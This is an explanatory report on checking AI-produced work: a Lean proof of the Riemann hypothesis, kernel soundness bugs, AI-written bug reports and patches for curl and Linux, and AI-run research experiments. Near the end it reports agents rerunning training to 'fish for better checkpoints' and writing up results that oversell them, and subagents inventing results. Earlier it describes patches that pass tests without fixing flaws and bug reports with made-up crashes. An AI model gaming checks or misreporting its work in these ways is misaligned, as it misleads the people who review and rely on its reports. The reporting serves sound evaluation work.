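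Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the rebuild, the axiom list, the kernel replay and the nanoda run. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he finished on 21 November and found no errors. Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the AI that helped write the proof also helped check it. Claude was running other people's programs, which is less worrying than if it had been giving its opinion of the argument. Anyone who distrusts the results can download the exported proof and run the checkers without Claude.

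At 13:55 UTC on 21 November, about 21 hours after Sutherland's rebuild finished, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement expressing "full confidence" in the proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed it. By then, dozens of people had rebuilt the files and obtained the same exported proof, and a second comparison tool had confirmed the theorem statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's questions one by one.

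### What the formal statement says

Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is that every complex number s for which ζ(s) = 0, except s = 1 and −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. An earlier formal statement lacked the exception for s = 1 and came close to being wrong, although the exception looks unnecessary because the zeta function has no value there.

Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to give ζ(1) one. Nobody chose this value, which follows from the function's defining formula and Mathlib's convention that 1/0 equals 0. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and the number theorist Jordan Ellenberg noticed the danger. If ζ(1) had happened to be 0, the number 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1. The formal hypothesis would then have been false regardless of where the genuine zeros are, and a few lines of valid Lean could have "disproved" it.

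David Loeffler and Michael Stoll worked out that Mathlib's value for zeta at s = 1 is (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. This is about −0.98 rather than zero, so the early statement was correct only by luck. The current statement explicitly excludes s = 1. Loeffler and Stoll published their account of the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), the year before the proof existed. Fukui calls the people who wrote and checked the definitions the effective referees of Alpöge's theorem.

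Sutherland also tested the statement by deriving consequences that don't mention the zeta function. Jeffrey Lagarias had shown that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number n, from 1 up, satisfies

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H log H,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. Sutherland linked the new theorem to this inequality through a formal proof that the two are equivalent. If Mathlib's zeta function were subtly wrong, that proof would probably have failed. A reader who has never seen Mathlib's definition can judge whether the inequality says what Lagarias meant.

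The release's three statements about L-functions needed more care because they did not come from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, and the strict inequality in 0 < Re s < 1 excludes them. With 0 ≤ Re s instead, the theorem would require those zeros to lie on the line Re s = 1/2, so it would be false and impossible to prove.

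Lean gives some protection against mistakes like these, because a statement that is false by accident has no proof. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it can compile. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, because the weaker statement may be true and have a valid proof.

The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, shows both effects. The company Axiom announced a formal proof that every such group appears on a certain list. About 5,600 lines of definitions specify the list, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the unusual cases. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and could not have a proof.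 But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would leave the theorem true but weaker, so somebody still has to read the definitions.

Buzzard also found that the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper's claimed main result is Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from section 5. A reader who counted every paper with a Lean file as formally proved would therefore be wrong for about 13% of them, even if every file compiled.

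### Bugs in Lean's kernel

A soundness bug is a mistake in a proof checker that lets it accept a proof of something false. The risk was topical in November because people had found several such bugs in Lean that summer. Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that very few had been found in earlier years. The number jumped in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding them.

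On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number N with 3N + 1. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that when a file defined a certain kind of nested object, part of the definition disappeared before the kernel checked it. Someone could hide an invalid expression in that part and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

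A second checker, nanoda, also accepted the file. Nanoda did check the part that Lean missed, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that the file also exploited. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who helped develop the proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, posted on Machine Logic on 30 July 2026, he wrote that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that got past the main kernel. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. These were deliberate tests, so Paulson may still be right that no second checker has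 exposed a false proof that somebody actually put forward. But the tests do show that the two programs usually fail in different places, which can't be said of several language models reading the same proof.

Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both under Breitner's close supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Lean's own kernel checked the proof, which assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler, the software that turns con-leche into a running program, could still cause a wrong answer. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. To get past both checkers, a false proof would have to exploit similar faults in two unrelated compilers. By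 the time of the joint statement, both programs had accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Even if all these programs were free of bugs, they could still be wrong if Lean's logic were inconsistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) compare that logic with ordinary set theory plus some extra assumptions about very large sets. They prove that both can prove exactly the same statements within a broad class about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form in that class, so a mathematician who accepts this set theory has no separate reason to doubt Lean's logic here.

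Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without somebody asking it to. Wrong or incomplete theorem statements are much more common in the public record. An editor with an hour for a Lean proof should therefore spend most of it on the statement and let the computer run the checkers.

### A shorter proof and the first guides

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein had checked the compact edition by the next day. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run, and its statements matched the challenge file exactly. The new version's repository still carried the notice that no mathematician had read the proof through.

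Its general plan is clear enough to describe. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together*, divides it into three stages:

1. A long argument in number theory shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to x do not rise much above √x, at least on some very long stretches of x.
2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would force those sums to grow larger than that, so no such zero exists.
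3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs any zero to the left of the line with one to the right, so the remaining zeros must lie on the line.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. It uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that carry information from one family of symmetric functions to another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length.

The first guides for human readers leave most of that stage unexplained. Rubinstein, working with Claude, Codex and Gemini, posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses without fully proving any of them. Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation on 2 December in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it also assumes the essential bound from number theory. Both guides explain why the bound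 implies the hypothesis, but readers have to rely on Lean for the bound itself.

On 24 November Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an online collaboration open to anyone, partly to produce a readable proof. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) welcomed the result and looked forward to learning the proof as mathematicians "collectively come to understand it".

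The check also left open how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude, and whether the method will solve other problems. It does not meet the rules for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Fukui argues that the wait no longer serves a purpose for problems that people can state formally in advance. That is right as far as correctness goes, but two years might still be useful for working out who contributed what.

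### Fermat's Last Theorem as a rehearsal

Mathematicians had some practice with Lean files of this size. On 4 September Anthropic had announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 17.4 million |
| Time | 11 days, largely without human help | Months of work guided by an expert |
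| Written proof beforehand | Yes, from 1995 | None published |
| Purpose | To test whether AI could formalize a known proof | To settle an open problem |

Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng began the project to see whether Claude could make any progress on the formalization. Anthropic reports that Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. It wrote about 1.2 million lines a day, while the Flyspeck team needed 20 work-years to produce half a million. Since 2024, Buzzard had been leading a human effort to formalize the same theorem, with funding for five years.

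This was worth very little as a check on Fermat's Last Theorem, because hardly anyone doubted a result that experts had studied for thirty years. But the project let Buzzard find out what checking such a file involves. He tried to compile the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer where it could do no damage, but soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

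An independent checker should not have to borrow equipment from the company whose work they are checking. By November the exported proof had made borrowing less necessary. Sutherland says anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on the exported Riemann proof without compiling Alpöge's files. Most laptops have less memory than that, but many mathematics departments own a suitable machine. The check takes under four minutes on 64 threads.

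### Why this proof was easy to triage

Almost all claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis are wrong. Another appeared on the same day, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted on his blog. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Persiflage thought the post was a mistake because it implicitly lent Vakil's authority to a proof that nobody had checked.

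Suppose an editor received both proofs and, knowing nothing else about them, gave each a 2% chance of being right. With stakes of 100 units either way, a perfect check of either proof gains 2 units on average. Reading Masullo's draft at an hour a page would take 940 hours, for a gain of about 0.002 units per hour. If reading the formal statement and running the programs took ten hours, checking Alpöge's proof would gain 0.2 units per hour, nearly a hundred times as much. The editor should therefore start with Alpöge's Lean proof, even though it is much longer.

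Several things made that check easier. Everyone already knew the result would matter, so nobody had to judge its importance. Experts had agreed on the formal statement years before, and all its terms were already in Mathlib, the only library the code depended on. The problem was so famous that dozens of people offered their time and computers. Much of their effort was duplication. The second and third rebuilds made it very unlikely that somebody had faked or bungled the first, but the thirtieth added almost no further assurance.

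Ordinary papers share few of these advantages. Their authors usually write the formal statement themselves, and often have to define new objects first. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions because Mathlib lacks the basic ones. That is an extreme case, but even fifty lines of unfamiliar definitions need an expert reader, and an ordinary paper won't attract enough readers to supply one.

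Mistakes are also easier to miss when nobody else is checking. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports using Buzzard's questions to check 26 small Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. An author who submits a Lean file should therefore say which version it needs, or a referee may waste time on a failure unrelated to the mathematics.

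Ordinary proofs, however, are far smaller, and authors can now do much of the formalization before they submit. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor formalizes his own papers with AI, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. An author is well placed to notice when a formal definition does not match the intended one, but also has a motive to overlook the mismatch. Fukui, whose formalization exposed the gap in his magic-square proof, recommends extra scrutiny whenever authors choose the statement themselves.

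In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a hasty one would be a waste at best and probably do lasting damage. Definitions are a large part of the difficulty. If a hundred AI-written libraries each define the same object slightly differently, a referee has to check a hundred definitions, whereas a theorem stated in Mathlib's terms uses definitions that experts have already read.

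Fukui also asks whether dozens of people would have run the same files overnight if they had come from an unknown author. The kernel would have produced the same result, but only if someone ran it. For a paper of normal length, a journal could run the check itself, since con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The journal would still have to find someone who knows the subject well enough to read the definitions.

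## AI-written code and bug reports

Volunteers could check the Riemann proof in a day because mathematicians had agreed years earlier on exactly what it had to prove. Few programs come with such a precise statement of what they must do, so maintainers have to judge whether a reported fault is real, whether it matters, and whether a proposed change fixes it without breaking something else. Curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, is one of the best-documented cases. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, and a team of seven handles its security reports.

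### curl's bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to do harm. The curl project's ran from April 2019 to 31 January 2026, paid more than $100,000 and turned up 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Daniel Stenberg explains why he closed it. The security team used to confirm more than 15% of reports, but fewer than 5% in 2025. Many of the unconfirmed reports were AI-written and wrong.

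In July 2025 Stenberg, who founded curl, estimated that a report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. The team therefore spent 10 to 80 person-hours per confirmed vulnerability when 15% of reports were real, and 30 to 240 when 5% were. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

Obviously bogus reports took a few minutes to dismiss, but a long, well-written one could take hours to disprove. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one such report, in which the function, the debugging session and the crash were all made up.

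Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the reason to send such reports. He decided against charging reporters a fee because handling international payments and refunds would create more work, and some honest reporters would be put off. Money can't fully explain the flood of reports, though, because HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, found no comparable rise at other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails.

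The invented reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026, but the total kept growing.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in all | about 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| March and April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | more than 1 a day | |
| One week in October 2026 | about 10 a day | |

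Better models probably improved the reports more than ending the bounty did. In *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, say they have seen the same improvement. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

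### Good reports still take time

Ten reports a day, at a minimum of 1.5 hours each, take at least 105 hours a week. Accurate reports also take longer than false ones, because somebody has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. People often tell Stenberg to ignore anything AI-written. In *ignore the slop*, he answers that most of these reports are correct, and that leaving a real flaw in place because an AI found it would harm curl's users.

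He can't drop the minor ones either. If curl refuses to list a real vulnerability in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will list it.

curl therefore changed who does the work. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announced that from 26 October the project would handle low- and medium-severity reports in public and keep only serious ones private. The team could quickly place more than 90% of recent submissions below the serious levels. Each report takes as many hours as before, but anyone can now help to assess it or write the fix. Attackers also get a slightly longer look at unfixed flaws, which Stenberg accepts because these flaws do limited damage. He sees little risk that reporters will post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, since they almost never understate what they have found.

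On 5 November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that the project had asked to join. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the flaw it warned about. Of all the reports, 91% identified a real problem but only 11% identified a vulnerability, partly because curl had recently become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability. Most of the reports described faults that no user had ever run into. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme.

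Stenberg is much happier with the security company Aisle. According to his *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), its engineers used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than anyone else has found. Aisle's staff also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code, doing some of the work their reports created.

### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic has searched for flaws across hundreds of open-source projects, mostly under an effort called Project Glasswing that began in April 2026. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gave these totals for 2 November:

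| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

A week later, the security company VulnCheck published a harsh review of the same data. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the fixed count had risen by just 15 since early September.

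Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whereas 217 counts only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The larger count is the fairer measure of the backlog, but it still leaves 4,458 reports without a known fix. Some of those will be false alarms or bugs that the maintainers have decided not to fix.

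An earlier reading of the dashboard shows how fast the backlog of unfixed flaws is growing. Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes. Over the next 164 days, the totals rose by about 21 reports and 3 fixes a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic reported no more. This projection is rough because fixes lag behind reports and may speed up.

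Anthropic says 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, but the firms had reviewed only 17% of all findings, and the rate counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers may never fix. It is compatible with curl's 11%, since the firms mainly judged whether a bug exists, whereas curl's team also asked whether it could hurt anyone. An analysis that VulnCheck cites found a similar gap in severity ratings. Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. When nearly every report is rated high or critical, maintainers can't use the rating to decide which one to open first.

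### Who checks the reports before a maintainer sees them

Anthropic originally had six outside firms reproduce each finding before anyone reported it. In October it said it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for every finding. This moved the checking of those reports from paid firms to projects that often rely on volunteers.

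Some of that checking was avoidable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that several November totals were lower than October's because many findings Anthropic had already reported turned out to duplicate one another. Anthropic could compare all its findings before sending them, but a maintainer has to read two reports to discover that they describe the same bug.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme that does more of the work before sending a bug report to maintainers. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce each finding by hand, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and write a fix in the style the maintainers prefer. The programme can send only as many reports as its engineers can check, so unchecked findings wait with the programme rather than with the maintainers.

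Money for the work is starting to arrive, but much of it pays for computing. TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was putting $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security. Credits can pay for a model to reproduce a bug or draft a fix, but not for the time of the maintainer who has to approve it.

### 948 drafted patches for Linux

OpenAI went further on 4 November by also drafting fixes. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system that found and validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and wrote a patch for each. The flaws could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control than they should have. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

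According to Stenberg's slides, handling a curl report takes hours to days. If a kernel maintainer needed eight hours to check each flaw and its patch, all 948 would take about 7,600 hours, or more than four work-years. At $50 an hour, the checking would cost roughly $380,000, less than a third of the computing cost. For ChatGPT's First Proof solutions, by contrast, the referees' time cost about fifty times as much as the computing. A laboratory could therefore pay for checking the kernel flaws from the same budget as the search, if it could find enough people who know the kernel.

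Maintainers can also reduce the number of bug reports they need to check by deleting code that nobody uses, which makes current and future reports about it irrelevant. TechSpot reports that most kernel flaws catalogued in 2026 are minor or affect obsolete drivers, and that the maintainers removed a batch of old drivers that year, along with all the code for ISDN, an outdated telephone technology.

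### What a reproducible failure proves

The quickest check on a bug report is to run its reproducer, a small program or input that is supposed to trigger the fault. If the program crashes, the fault exists. VentureBeat explains that Anthropic's researchers began with memory errors because monitoring tools detect them automatically and leave little room for dispute. Running the reproducer also exposes an invented crash log, which someone only reading the report might miss.

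AI has made good reproducers easy to write, so they are now less useful for deciding which reports matter. Stenberg complains of reports that demonstrate real failures in curl, but only by combining its options in ways no real application would.

A reproducer also cannot show that the behaviour is wrong. In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl and sent Stenberg a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described.

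### What a passing test suite proves

For a proposed change, the usual cheap check is a test suite, a collection of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A suite can approve a wrong change because it tries only some inputs. Here is an attempt to give the length of February:

```
def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
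```

A test suite can accept incorrect code. For example, a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes tests for 2023 and 2024 but is wrong for 2100, which is not a leap year. A suite can also reject a correct change. If a test requires the exact error message "invalid year" but the instructions never specified the wording, a correct solution that prints "year out of range" fails.

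SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and runs tests on its fixes. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model could pass by remembering a fix instead of working it out.

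It is especially easy to write a security patch that passes the tests but is wrong. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program does. Few patches met that standard. The models often blocked one route and missed others, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Newer models may do better, and six hard cases are little evidence of how models handle routine ones.

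An informal trial on Linux had a better result. AI Beat (2026) reports that the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman used what he called "a really stupid prompt" to generate 60 patches, and about two thirds were correct. The wrong ones still pointed to fairly real problems. This suggests that maintainers can triage AI patches by treating a bad patch as a bug report and writing the fix independently.

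A test suite also loses value as a filter once contributors can run it themselves. An AI agent can revise its code until every check passes, much as an author can revise a paper until an AI referee stops objecting. In January 2026 Stenberg wrote that AI-written code changes were no burden for curl, because nobody had to look at one until it had passed about 200 automatic checks. By October they had become a burden. Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October describes a steep rise in AI-assisted changes of uneven quality, some from people who didn't seem to understand what they were submitting.

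curl now lets each contributor have only two changes open at a time. arXiv's limit of two papers a month is fixed, but a curl contributor can submit another change as soon as the maintainers have dealt with an earlier one. The limit therefore loosens when the maintainers have time and tightens when they don't.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Maintainers decline to merge many working changes into a program because a change may duplicate existing code, do more than anyone asked or make the next change harder. Stenberg says that writing the first version is easy compared with the real task of maintaining it for decades.

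FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. A maintainer's willingness to merge is closer to what projects need than a passing test suite, but it depends on judgement, and maintainers can disagree, as referees can.

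Talking to the contributor helps a maintainer judge a change, provided the contributor understands the code. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the changes people send to his terminal program. Over the past year, these changes went from mostly wrong to roughly right. But some contributors still paste his objections into a chatbot and send back whatever it writes, and he could get the same answers faster by asking the chatbot himself. The curl project now tells contributors, in its disclosure policy, to explain their work briefly in their own words.

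### Proofs about programs

A formal proof can establish that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, including those no test tries. Somebody who knows what the program is for still has to decide whether the specification requires enough, as with the formal statement of a theorem. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and Lean would accept a proof of that. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. The same gap could arise with con-leche, the proof checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. A checker that rejected everything would also satisfy that statement, so it matters that con-leche accepts all of Mathlib. A formal proof about a program also assumes that the compiler and the hardware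 work correctly.

In curl's arguments over AI-written bug reports, the two sides often agreed on what the program does but disagreed about whether it should do that, so a proof would not have settled most of them.

### Code review inside AI laboratories

AI companies are also short of checkers for their own code. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who spent only ten minutes a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would need seven and a half hours to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing, but at this volume they must also skim, leave some code unread or have models read it.

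Anthropic says it uses Claude to review its code and has found this extremely effective for security, but that is the company's opinion, not a measured defect rate. When related models write and review the same code, they may also miss the same errors, as the AI referees of the Manin proof apparently did.

OpenAI has released figures for one narrow job, finding out why ChatGPT has become slower. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) gives the results for just over three months:

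| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Investigations by Codex agents | over 1,700 |
| Cause found | over 600 |
| Fix proposed | about 400 |
| Released fix matched or drew on the agent's suggestion | about 50 |
| Agent's fix released exactly as written | about 15 |

Engineers released fewer than 4% of the proposed fixes unchanged. They may have preferred a different solution or not yet reached the case, so the rest were not necessarily wrong. But the agents saved far more work on diagnosis than on repair. An engineer can test a diagnosis by removing the suspected cause and measuring whether the service speeds up. Before releasing a fix, the engineer also has to consider what else it might affect.

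curl divides reviewing between people and models more explicitly. People decide whether a change fits the program's design, and a person approves everything that goes in. AI reviewers look for slips, and in a complicated change they often find one or two more after the people have run out of objections. Stenberg thinks each catches things the other misses, so he uses both.

None of these figures shows how many defects get past review. A laboratory could estimate that by counting the changes it later had to undo or repair, and comparing how often this happened to changes that a person read in full and to changes that only a model reviewed. Engineers would need to choose the changes for full reading at random, because otherwise they would pick the riskiest ones and human review would look worse than it is. Even then, the count would mostly reflect mistakes that cause visible failures, since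 a security flaw can go unnoticed in working code for years.

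## AI-run experiments: claims without a proof checker

A maintainer can often settle a bug report by running one short program, but checking an experimental claim, such as that a new training method improves a language model, may take days of computing. Even then, a second run won't give exactly the same number as the first. AI agents can now do all the engineering for such experiments, so conferences already short of reviewers can expect many more of these claims.

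### Why an experiment is harder to check than a proof

A Lean file contains everything a checker needs. An experimental paper describes what happened on somebody's computers and leaves most of it out. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method raises a model's test score from 60% to 62%. The claim could be misleading for several reasons:

- The data: some of the test questions were also in the training material.
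- The code: a bug gave the new method more training than the old one.
- The comparison: the authors tuned their own method carefully and ran the old one with poor settings.
- The write-up: the authors ran the experiment many times and reported only the best result.

The last problem is easy to underestimate. Training involves chance, so scores vary from run to run. The table assumes that the new method offers no improvement, so both methods average 60%, and that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

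| Runs | Average of the best score | Chance that the best is at least 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 2% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 11% |
| 10 | 61.5% | 21% |
| 20 | 61.9% | 37% |

A referee who sees only the reported 62% can't tell how many runs produced it.

### Epoch's test of inventing a training method

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a recent human invention they had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours each on GPUs, the chips used for training. The agents had to think of a new method, program it, test it and write it up without internet access. The GPU time cost thousands of dollars.

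Epoch measured each agent's improvement as a percentage of SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the improvements that the task allowed, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which let luck raise their scores, and their records show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own. Both write-ups described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had drawn on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups oversold the methods' novelty without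 being directly untrue, so a referee checking for false statements might not have found any.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it never mentioned in its write-up. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main novelty, although that change added little to its score. Even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text, the model did not match the published result. These results concern a single invention, so the percentages may not hold for others.

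### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. They then asked researchers who had written those papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, to review the results. One question was whether researchers can separate and control a model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other called for a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data.

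Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People fixed one bug in the software running the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer rewrites, but did none of the research engineering.

The reviewers gave the personality paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent had hand-picked the traits, poorly justified its small training set and apparently made important choices after seeing results. The agent behind the TabPFN paper had tried a few signals from inside TabPFN, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion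 "a huge leap". Both reviewers found the papers very hard to read.

The agents had already received much of this criticism from AI reviewers. Their own review program never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews mixed the decisive objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

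Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. Subagents, to which the main agents delegated work, reported invented or distorted results five times, but the main agents had instructions to double-check them and caught all five cases. One agent supplied a script that reproduced all its results, but rerunning it would not have revealed that the paper's experiments didn't support its conclusions.

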